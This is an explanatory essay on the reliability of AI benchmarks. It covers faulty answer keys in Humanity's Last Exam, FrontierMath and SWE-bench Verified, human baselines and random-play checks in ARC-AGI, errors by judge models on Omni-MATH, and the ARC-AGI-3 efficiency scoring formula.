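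In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, examined the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. It used human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and concluded that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that the element is probably a solid and probably too reactive to count as noble.

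The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with the answer key about 18% of the time. Neither figure is exactly an error rate, because a published paper or an expert can contradict a correct answer. But even 18% is a lot for a test on which the leading models' scores are often only a few points apart.

Zhai and colleagues checked the exam in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged whether each question, its answer and its worked solution were valid. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. An internal team then weighed the experts' judgments and the models' results, and passed a question only if it saw no problem with the question or the answer.

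The second stage was for questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models sometimes suggested others, and the internal team chose or combined them, changing as little as possible. One chemistry question was impossible to solve with the masses it stated. With the correct values, three proteins and three lipids total 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and each lipid has a mass of 1,501 daltons, which identifies it as cardiolipin.

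One published count has 668 confirmed questions instead of 641, and correspondingly fewer repaired ones. Both counts have 689 uncertain questions, often because checking them would take rare expertise or because experts disagreed. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could determine what was correct.

These counts make the test look worse than it was, because many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking. The effect on scores is a better measure of how faulty the test was. Where the team had changed the question or the answer, seven models' average accuracy rose by about 34 points, from 14% to 48%. On the full text-only set, it rose by about 9 points. If the scores on all other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up roughly a quarter of the set (9/34).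 An unknown number of the 689 uncertain questions are also faulty.

The order of the seven models stayed the same, as on FrontierMath, but the gaps narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the faulty questions, Gemini had matched the old key 19% of the time and DeepSeek 8%, but the two did about equally well on those questions after the repairs. A model can match a faulty key by working out what a badly worded question was meant to ask or by making the same mistake as the author. It may also have seen the answer, since the questions are public. So faults don't always lower every model's score by the same amount, and the simple formula for FrontierMath is only an approximation.

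### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that AI models failed. This filtering makes a test harder, but it also makes errors more common among the questions that remain, because a model will usually be marked wrong on a question with an incorrect answer key, regardless of its ability.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them faulty, and the benchmark keeps only the questions that models get wrong. If the models solve 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. If the models' answers to all 50 faulty questions are marked wrong, those remain too. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% of the submissions to 34% of the 145 questions on the test.

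In general, if a share e of the submissions is faulty and models solve a share p of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

If e is 5%, the faulty share of the surviving questions is 15% when models solve 70% of the sound questions, 34% when they solve 90%, and 72% when they solve 98%. This share rises as the models used for filtering get better.

The formula assumes that models always fail faulty questions. If they match a faulty key a share q of the time, e(1 − q) replaces e wherever e stands alone. The seven models matched the faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam 14% of the time on average, and using that value for q lowers the 34% only to 31%. The filter would stop concentrating errors only if models matched faulty keys as often as they solved sound questions. This could happen where a question's author made a very common mistake that the models also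 made.

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempted questions (19%) made the models fail and went on to human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had been faulty and all of those had passed this filter, they would have made up 27% of the questions reviewers received. This estimate is rough, partly because contributors could reword a question and try again. Rewording probably increased the share of faulty questions, since one way to make a model fail is to make the question less clear.

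The repaired questions provide some evidence that this happened. After the repairs, the seven models averaged 48% on the questions that had been faulty and 40% on the whole revised test, so the repaired questions were easier on average than the others. The filter would produce this pattern because it let in sound questions only if they were hard, but could let in an easy question if its answer key was wrong. Another possible explanation is that AI models helped with the repairs, which might have moved some of the new answers towards what models tend to say.

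As models improve, faulty items also make up a growing share of the ones they fail on any test, even if nobody filtered the questions at the start. Suppose 5% of the items are faulty and a model solves 95% of the sound ones. About half of the items it fails (51%) are then faulty. The last few points before 100% are therefore a poor measure of ability, and a model could score 99% on such a test only by matching some of the wrong keys.

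An audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found the same pattern. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from real open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's change to the code works. Software developers had screened all 500 tasks for fairness in 2024. OpenAI published the audit in February 2026. It covered 138 of the tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that a correct program didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description hadn't specified. One task's tests required a function with a particular name, which the description never gave.

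OpenAI had picked tasks that its model found difficult, so 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. The real rate is probably somewhat higher, but even at 16%, no honest solver could expect to score far above 84%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, both because of the flawed tasks and because models had seen some of the tasks in training.

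### Auditing with AI

AI models now do well enough on these tests to help find errors in them. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should check the key. Unusually low confidence may also point to an unclear question. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Wrong keys can make a model look overconfident, because its correct answers are marked wrong. This accounted for much of GPT-5.2's apparent overconfidence on the faulty questions. The mismatch between its stated confidence and its marks fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, on a scale where lower is better.

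An audit by a model may favour that model. Suppose that models A and B are equally good and take a test of 100 questions, 20 of which have wrong keys. Each answers 12 of those 20 correctly, but only 8 of these questions are the same for both. If A audits the test and people correct the 12 keys that it can show to be wrong, A gains 12 points and B gains 8, so A leads by 4 points even though every correction was right.

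If the people checking A's work also accept some of its mistakes, the bias gets worse. Using several models from different companies should help, because B's 4 missing corrections would then turn up as well, but it won't catch mistakes that all the models share. Nobody will flag a wrong key that all the models agree with, and if they all reject a correct key, their agreement will look like strong evidence that the key is wrong.

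The results so far show no sign of a large bias of this sort. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and some are on the Qwen team, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from the revision, slightly less than the average of 9. On FrontierMath, models ranked similarly before and after the audit, which suggests that it didn't greatly favour any of them. A bias of two or three points would be hard to detect in either case, though, and can decide which of two leading models comes first.

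Human review of the flagged items, which Epoch AI promised in its May notice, is a good way to catch false alarms. An expert can often check a specific objection, such as a missed case in step four, much faster than they could solve the whole problem. But a reviewer who starts from the model's argument may be too easily persuaded by it, just as the original reviewers may have been by the author's. Reviewing only the flagged items also misses any errors in the items that the AI passed. An organiser can estimate how many there are by having people check a random sample of those items. If they check 30 and find nothing wrong, the error rate among the passed items is probably below 10%, but it could easily be 5%.

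A stricter method is blind re-solving, in which an expert works through the question without seeing the key or any model's answer. In blind peer review, by contrast, the reviewer has the author's solution to follow. If the expert gets the same twelve-digit number as the author, the key is almost certainly right. The auditing model also can't bias the expert's answer, unless the expert used that model for help.

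The main drawback is the time required from experts, since the hardest FrontierMath problems take a specialist days. Even if each solver needed only eight hours per problem, two solvers for each of the 338 problems would need about 5,400 hours, or three years of full-time work by people who are hard to find. The experts will also make mistakes. Suppose they solve 80% of the sound problems and 5% of the keys are wrong. They would disagree with the key on 24% of the problems (all of the faulty 5%, plus a fifth of the other 95%), and the key would be right in about four out of five of those cases. Someone would then have to settle each disagreement, and would naturally turn to the author's solution or a model's argument.

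Blind re-solving is also poor at finding unstated assumptions, because an expert from the author's own field may make the same ones and get the same answer. Someone from a neighbouring field would be more likely to notice them, and a model might be too. It therefore seems sensible to have AI models check every item and people re-solve a random sample plus the most disputed ones.

A benchmark can also do without an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the official run, and four other models solved none. The results could still be wrong if a problem was mistranslated into Lean. Google's collection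 of formal conjectures already included 50 of the statements, and AI translated the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors and is looking for more experts to review them. A small mistranslation could turn an unsolved problem into an easy one, which would raise scores, whereas the errors in FrontierMath mostly lowered them.

The method also requires the model to do more than solve the problem. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's standard library didn't yet contain. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still score zero because it ran out of budget while writing the proof in Lean.

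## Whether people can solve it and luck cannot

Besides a correct answer key, a test that compares machines with people needs evidence that people can solve its puzzles and that pressing buttons at random won't solve them. If no person can solve a puzzle, a machine that fails it may still have every ability that people have. And a machine with no ability at all could solve a puzzle if pressing buttons at random were enough.

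Some tests deliberately do without human solvers. FrontierMath Erdős contains only problems that nobody had solved, so it can show that a model has gone beyond what people have done, but not whether it has ordinary human abilities. ARC-AGI's designers instead look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so their comparison of the two is only as reliable as the evidence that people find the tasks easy.

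### Testing members of the public

The evidence that people could solve ARC-AGI-1 was thin. Two people tried the hidden tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues count the lack of a proper human study among the weaknesses they wanted to fix in ARC-AGI-2.

Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people tried candidate puzzles in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. A task can have more than one test grid to fill in, and participants solved 62% of the 13,405 grids they attempted. A task was kept only if at least two people had solved at least one of its grids within two tries. In the finished test, two to ten people had attempted each task, at least two had solved it, and the success rate on attempted grids was 66%.

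Occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles showed no clear relationship with the results. This supports the claim that the tasks need no special training.

ARC-AGI-3 required a new study because the people tested had to be new to each game. ARC Prize already had records from people who had played three preview games online, but it didn't use them for scoring. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that some of these people might have played anonymously before logging in.

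Instead, it held weekly sessions in San Francisco, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing. Participants got one attempt at each game and played about nine games in 90 minutes. They were reminded to stop at 20 minutes and cut off at 30. Pay was about the same as before. *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, but the data release gives 458 participants. Chollet, answering readers on Hacker News, wrote that many testers were unemployed or under-employed, and contrasted them with the PhDs who provide the baseline for many other benchmarks.

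If fewer than two of the ten or so people who tried a game finished every level, the developers watched the replays to see where people got stuck, then revised the game.

Requiring two finishers rules out a game that only one exceptional person could finish, but a game that is too hard for most people can still pass. If only one person in ten can finish a game, it has about a 26% chance of passing its first test with a group of ten. The foundation tested 414 candidates for a final set of 135 and gave revised games another chance, so a few games that most people can't finish would probably have passed.

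An independent study confirms that other people can also solve the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recruited 64 people online and asked them to think aloud as they played. The collection contains only successful runs, 144 of them across all 25 public games, so it can't show how often people fail. It does show that players draw on more than basic ideas about objects and space. In about a quarter of the runs, people compared the game with something they already knew. One took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object behaved differently. Language models made such comparisons about as often, in 22% of their successful runs, so this doesn't obviously favour people or models.

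### What "humans can solve 100%" means

The 100% figure combines the successes of many people, since the average participant made only about six recorded attempts.

The published results for the 25 public games give a better idea of how ordinary people do. Players finished every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. ARC Prize says five or more people typically finished each game, which is true of 16 of the 25.

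A model that fails bp35 has therefore done no worse than most of the people who tried it. ARC Prize argues that a failure shows a gap between AI and people. This argument depends on ordinary people being able to do the task, so it is much stronger for r11l than for bp35.

A model's score includes partial credit for games it didn't finish and deductions for wasted actions, so the fairest comparison is with people's scores under the same formula. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since it was explaining its own model's poor results, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public records. A forum user called momom2 used the paper's graphs to get a rougher estimate of 40% to 80%.

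The 48% may understate what people can do. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, on top of a fee of about $130, which gave them little incentive to persist. Half of the failed attempts that ended within 20 minutes were over in less than five, so many people seem to have given up early. But the foundation raised the figures by excluding people who had rushed through the games with little effort.

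momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measures to get the result they wanted. The two numbers do measure different things, since only the AI figure is an average score. When the test came out in March 2026, the correction would have made little difference, because a gap between 48% and 1% is still enormous. It mattered more by July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the settings OpenAI preferred. The second figure looks poor beside 100% but is not far below the average tester.

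The leading models have since passed both standards. ARC Prize lists scores on the hidden set of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 98% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Which people set the baseline

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the person with the second-lowest number of actions. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize switched to the median person on 14 April 2026, after finding at least one level where an unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to reach. Under the original baseline, that bad luck could dominate a score.

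Later descriptions of the baseline sound different but agree. *ARC-AGI-3*, in its April revision, refers to the "upper-median" player, and the September report on GPT-6 Astra refers to the median among players who completed the level. The rule in force, as ARC Prize sets it out in its documentation, is to take everyone who completed a level, rank them from fewest actions to most, and pick the middle one. If there are two in the middle, the slower one sets the baseline. With n finishers, that is the person in place

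⌊n/2⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. Both four and five finishers give third place.

People who never completed the level don't count at all. This hardly matters on an easy level, but on a hard one it turns the median into a high standard. In bp35, the published replays show how the 14 players dropped out towards the end:

| Level of bp35 | Players who completed it | Player who sets the baseline |
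|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 5th of 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 4th of 14 |
| 9 | 2 | 2nd of 14 |

If the foundation had ranked all 14 players on level 9, with the 12 who didn't complete it at the bottom, the median player would have been someone who failed, and no number of actions could have represented that person. The foundation's documentation accurately describes the baseline as typical *proficient* performance, but its report on Astra uses the phrase "the median tested human", which suggests someone more ordinary.

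The April change also had less effect than it appears to on the hardest levels, because with two or three finishers the new rule still picks the second-best player. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so if the baselines come from these plays, the final levels of those games kept the same baseline. One or two people's habits can then determine how strict the level is. momom2 makes the related complaint that the baseline is close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others.

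Leaving out the people who failed makes a weak model's gap with humans look wider and a strong model's success more impressive. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. On the hard levels, that meant beating nearly everyone who had tried, including all those who never finished. But the baseline comes from members of the public who had at most half an hour per game, and keen puzzle players might set a much lower one.

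### Mathematicians on FrontierMath

Ordinary people aren't expected to solve FrontierMath, so its human baseline comes from a 2025 competition among strong mathematics students and specialists. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, which was held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 40 participants formed eight teams and had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

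The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a leading model at the time, solved about 22%, all of which at least one team had also solved.

The average human score understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it is too generous, because it gives the humans up to eight tries against the model's one. Epoch AI thought the true human score on these 23 problems lay between 20% and 30%.

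The competition also had a larger share of research-level problems, the hardest kind, than FrontierMath as a whole (70% against 40%). Adjusting for this raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%, but it also put o4-mini at 37%, when the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubted the method but still gave 30% to 50% as the most informative human range.

Time limits probably held the teams back further. They had an average of 12 minutes per problem, though members could divide the work. People who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The problems also came from FrontierMath before an audit found errors in 42% of it, so some of the teams' correct answers may have been marked wrong because the answer key was wrong.

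For all three tests, the average result is well below the share of items that someone managed to solve:

| Test | Who took it | Average result | Share that someone solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Members of the public | 66% of attempted grids | 100% of tasks, by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Members of the public | 42% of plays finished; estimated score 48% | 100% of games, by at least two people |
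| FrontierMath competition | Eight teams of students and specialists | 19% of problems | 35% of problems, by at least one team |

ARC Prize advertises the figure in the right-hand column, partly because it kept only tasks that would make that figure 100%. Epoch AI published both figures and didn't choose its 23 problems based on whether people had solved them.

### Ruling out random play

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player who understands nothing can still press buttons. The foundation used software to check that this wouldn't work.

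One program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps and should not beat any level. Another plays for 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level after the first. A further million-step run covers all levels, mainly to expose crashes and other rare bugs.

The opening level is a deliberately easy tutorial, and the designers accept that a random player will sometimes win it. On the first level of the game ls20, the chance is exactly 1 in 355. This seems to conflict with the 50,000-step check. If a try lasted 100 steps, the program would get 500 tries and would win at least once about 76% of the time. Presumably the foundation waives the rule for tutorials. A lucky win has little effect on a game's score because the opening level has the least weight.

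A long run of failures can't by itself show that a win is extremely unlikely. If each try lasts 100 steps, a million steps make 10,000 tries, and it would be unsurprising for all of them to fail even if the true chance of a win were 2 in 10,000. The foundation wanted that chance to be no more than 1 in 10,000, so it also calculated it directly from a map of each level.

The map is a graph. Each point is a distinct state of the game, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. A program begins at the start of the level, tries every available action, and repeats this from each new state it reaches. If two routes lead to the same state, the program merges them. Once the map is complete, the chance of a random win from any state is the average of the chances from the states one action away:

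P(s) = (P(s₁) + P(s₂) + … + P(sₖ)) / k

Here k is the number of available actions, and P is 1 for a win and 0 for a game over. Large levels have too many states to map completely, but the program can still set limits on the chance of winning. For instance, treating every unexplored state as a win gives an upper limit.

The 1-in-10,000 limit isn't hard to meet. If a level offers four actions at each turn and only one sequence wins, a player choosing at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting six moves right in a row and a 1 in 16,384 chance of getting seven, so a winning sequence of seven moves is enough. The testing software also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, which leaves it few chances to win by luck.

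### Search as a substitute for understanding

Random play is the weakest baseline a designer could choose. A system can search huge numbers of possibilities in a sensible order while understanding very little about the game.

The 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 showed how far trial and error can go. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and focused on those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels. The runner-up, which built a graph of the states it had seen, scored 6.71%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as exploring as many actions as possible, hoping to find a winning combination by chance. Judged by score alone, both would look like better players than the language models tested at launch, none of which reached 1%, but those models were tested on the final version, which had different games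 and scoring.

ARC-AGI-1 had the same weakness. In its first competition, in 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, but the teams together solved 49%, and most of the successful teams used brute-force search through possible programs. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the test might reward computing power instead of reasoning. They designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such search, and the results suggest it does. Icecuber, the winning program from 2020, scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues also advise readers to ignore ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5%, because simple tricks or coincidences could produce them.

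Designers could run a stricter check than random play by testing the best low-compute search program on every game before release. If it did well, they would know that a good score didn't require much understanding. ARC-AGI-3's penalty for extra actions partly addresses this problem, because a search program usually needs far more actions than a person. Testing before release would also let the designers remove a level that can be won by luck, instead of only lowering the score for a lucky win.

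### Whether the public games are easier

If a benchmark's public and hidden items aren't equally hard, neither scores nor human baselines from one set apply to the other.

In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues sorted the tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point across the public, semi-private and private sets. This is the most direct solution, though tasks that are equally hard for people might not be equally hard for a model.

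ARC-AGI-3 abandoned equal difficulty between its public and hidden games. The designers wanted the public games to be a friendly introduction, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden ones as significantly harder for both people and AI. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) used this difference to explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%).

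The current version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* instead describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set and tells readers to expect higher scores on the hidden games. This version links to the report on Astra, so it dates from September 2026 or later. It gives no reason for the reversal.

The simplest explanation is a mistake in the policy. The foundation could also have changed the hidden set, but it hasn't announced a change.

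Both descriptions could be true, for different models. Suppose half the games in set A are very easy and half are very hard, while all the games in set B are of medium difficulty. A weak model might solve a fifth of the easy games and score 10% on A and 2% on B. A strong model might solve all the easy games, a fifth of the hard ones and most of the medium ones, and score 60% on A and 90% on B. The public games vary widely, from r11l, which everybody finished, to bp35, which hardly anyone did. If the hidden games vary less, stronger models could have reversed the gap after July. Published scores can't confirm this, and models that score near 100% on both sets don't help to test it.

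Chance could also explain much of the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public set has only 25 games and the semi-private set 55, and a model's score can vary widely from game to game. If the scores for individual games had a standard deviation of 25 points, two sets of these sizes drawn from the same pool would often differ by about 6 points, and Sol's gap was 5.5. Opus 4.8 had a gap in the same direction, but it played the same games, so its result adds less evidence than results on new games would. Familiarity with the public games would also raise scores on them.

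The designers' stated intention and both early results favour the paper's account, at least for the models available before September. The reversal in the policy doesn't affect which submissions ARC Prize accepts, because a new ARC-AGI-3 score is accepted if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other in either direction. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2. But a reader who trusted the policy would find Sol's higher public score suspicious, even though it is what the paper's account would lead them to expect.

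The uncertainty also limits the use of OpenAI's human estimate of 48%, which applies to the public games. It is a fair comparison for Sol's 13.3% on those games but not for its 7.8% on the hidden set, where the average person might score lower or higher. The foundation also tested people on the hidden games but has released detailed human results only for the public ones. It could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the average human score on each hidden set, which wouldn't reveal anything about the games.

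## How answers become a score

After a model has answered every item, the tester must decide which answers are right and how to combine the marks into one number. These decisions can affect the ranking. On one large mathematics test, using a different marker changed which model came first.

### Five ways of marking

Any marker can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work. How this happens depends on the method:

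| Method | Correct work fails when | Wrong work passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | the answer has a different form | a guess happens to match |
| Checking program | the program doesn't recognise a valid answer | the program tests less than the question asks |
| Machine-checked proof | the model can't put its proof into formal language | the formal statement differs from the real problem |
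| Human graders | a grader misunderstands an unusual argument | a grader overlooks a gap |
| Judge model | the judge can't see that two expressions are equal | the judge takes two different answers to be the same |

Exact match suits the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because each grid can be written in only one way. In mathematics, it would mark 2/4 wrong if the reference answer were 1/2.

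A checking program can accept equivalent forms, and for some questions it doesn't need an answer key. For example, it can check a proposed pair of factors of a large number by multiplying them. FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's set of 50 unsolved problems, works this way, with a separate program for each problem. The programs are hard to get right. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs for them couldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. A program that tests examples also gives no credit for a proof that no example exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this format, so even a perfect mathematician would not get full marks.

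Adamczewski and Bloom use machine-checked proof for their 68 Erdős conjectures, which removes nearly all doubt about whether an accepted proof is valid. A program named Comparator holds a trusted copy of each conjecture. It accepts a submission only if the submission proves exactly that statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and passes a fresh check in Lean's logical core. Without these conditions, a model could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining a word in it, or add the conjecture as an assumption. The scoring is rigid, however. Mathematicians often consider work on a conjecture finished once someone proves that it implies a famous unsolved problem, but such a proof scores zero here.

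First Proof is a project that tests AI on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research. In its second round, thirty human referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could ask for revisions instead of failing a flawed proof, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. But the judgments were partly subjective, and the organisers will need referees again for every new system.

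Graders also disagree, and the raw percentage of agreement can flatter them. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time (81% both pass, 1% both fail). A chance-corrected measure removes this effect:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders with the same pass rates agreed on 85% of answers, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, their chance-corrected agreement would be only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main problems, so the share in the whole field could be different.

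### When the judge is weaker than the model

Humanity's Last Exam uses a judge model because judge models are much cheaper than referees and more flexible than checking programs. However, a judge model may misgrade an answer it can't interpret correctly.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. They first cleaned the collection and set aside 247 problems that this kind of judge couldn't mark sensibly. One of these asked for an estimate, and GPT-5's answer was worth 18.44 points out of 20 under the problem's own scoring rule, but the judge marked it wrong.

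Five models answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and GPT-5 mini, a newer general-purpose model, each marked all the answers. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. Omni-Judge gave Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 lower scores than GPT-5 mini did, by about 3 points on the easiest of four tiers and by 7 to 12 points on the hardest. The overall difference was negligible for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

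Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Leaving out the cases where the problem or the key was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to see that two answers were equivalent. In one case the key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified this to

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉

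where the brackets mean rounding up. The two are equal (for n = 4, both give 7). Omni-Judge rejected the answer because the key contained no rounding.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the judges disagreed, about 8% of GPT-5's, so it isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the sample was typical, Omni-Judge mismarked roughly 7% of GPT-5's answers, or nearly 300, plus any that both judges got wrong. GPT-5's total score hardly changed because some of the errors raised it and others lowered it. A nearly correct total is therefore weak evidence that a judge marks individual answers accurately.

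The stronger judge, GPT-5 mini, also made mistakes. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 85 is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general description that covered every pair. Although Omni-Judge marked this answer right, GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been told to treat the key as correct.

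Ballon and colleagues recommend treating the questions, the model and the judge together as the benchmark. This matters most when scores are high. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, a model that makes no mistakes will score 95%, and the missing 5 points will look like the model's mistakes. Running a second judge and having experts settle the disagreements takes fairly little work, but it misses errors that both judges make.

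### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't need a judge, because the game registers when a player has completed a level. The difficult choices come in turning a list of action counts into a score. The benchmark's measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), starts with each level:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the AI took. A level that it didn't complete scores 0. For a game with n levels, of which the AI completed the first k, the game score is the smaller of two quantities:

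(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The total is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels. A system matches the human baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last.

| Level (and weight) | h/a | Squared | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
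| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | 4.75 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or 31.7%. Without the squaring it would be 6.5/15, or 43.3%.

The designers squared the ratio because they thought half marks were too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. They gave later levels more weight because a player can sometimes pass the tutorial by luck, while the last level requires everything the player has learned. The public games have six to ten levels, so the first level is worth between 2% and 5% of a game and the last between 18% and 29%. Scoring each level separately also stops one long level from outweighing several short ones.

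The cap on each level limits the effect of shortcuts. Without it, if people needed 20 actions and an AI found a shortcut that took 2, the squared ratio would be 100, and that level would dominate the game's score. The cap on the game stops efficiency from making up for levels the system never finished. In a five-level game, a system that completes four can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used.

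The founding paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, is inconsistent about the cap on a level's score. Its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.15², or 132%, but its prose gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* now sets the maximum at 115%. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), which present systems built to play the games, also write the formula with the cap after the squaring. A system therefore earns the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

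Until 14 April 2026, the cap was 100%. ARC Prize raised it because players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. In a five-level game, a player far ahead on the first four levels who took 25% more actions than the baseline on the fifth would have scored 88% under the old cap and now scores 98%. Together with the switch to the median baseline, the change raised scores by only about half a point overall.

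Under the current rule, a player can get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize wrote that an AI system with 100% has matched or beaten the baseline on all of them. A player with the maximum bonus on the first four of five levels can take nearly 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100%.

### Whether efficiency should count

Scoring by the number of actions penalizes systems that rely on trial and error, and the count means the same thing for a person and a machine. Outside games, actions tend to cost money or break things, so an agent that needs fewer of them is more useful.

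One objection is that RHAE mixes two abilities, completing levels and doing so in few actions. Two systems with quite different weaknesses could both score about 20% on a five-level game: one that played the first two levels as well as people do and then got stuck, and one that finished all five but took 2.2 times as many actions as people. The formula can also reward efficiency on a solved level more than finishing a new one. In the worked example, finishing the fifth level with twice the baseline number of actions would add about 8 points, while matching the baseline on the fourth, which the system had already solved, would add 20.

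Players also may not know that efficiency counts. The prompt published with the benchmark tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't mention that actions are counted. People received the same prompt, so the comparison is even-handed, but a curious player loses points for exploring more than necessary.

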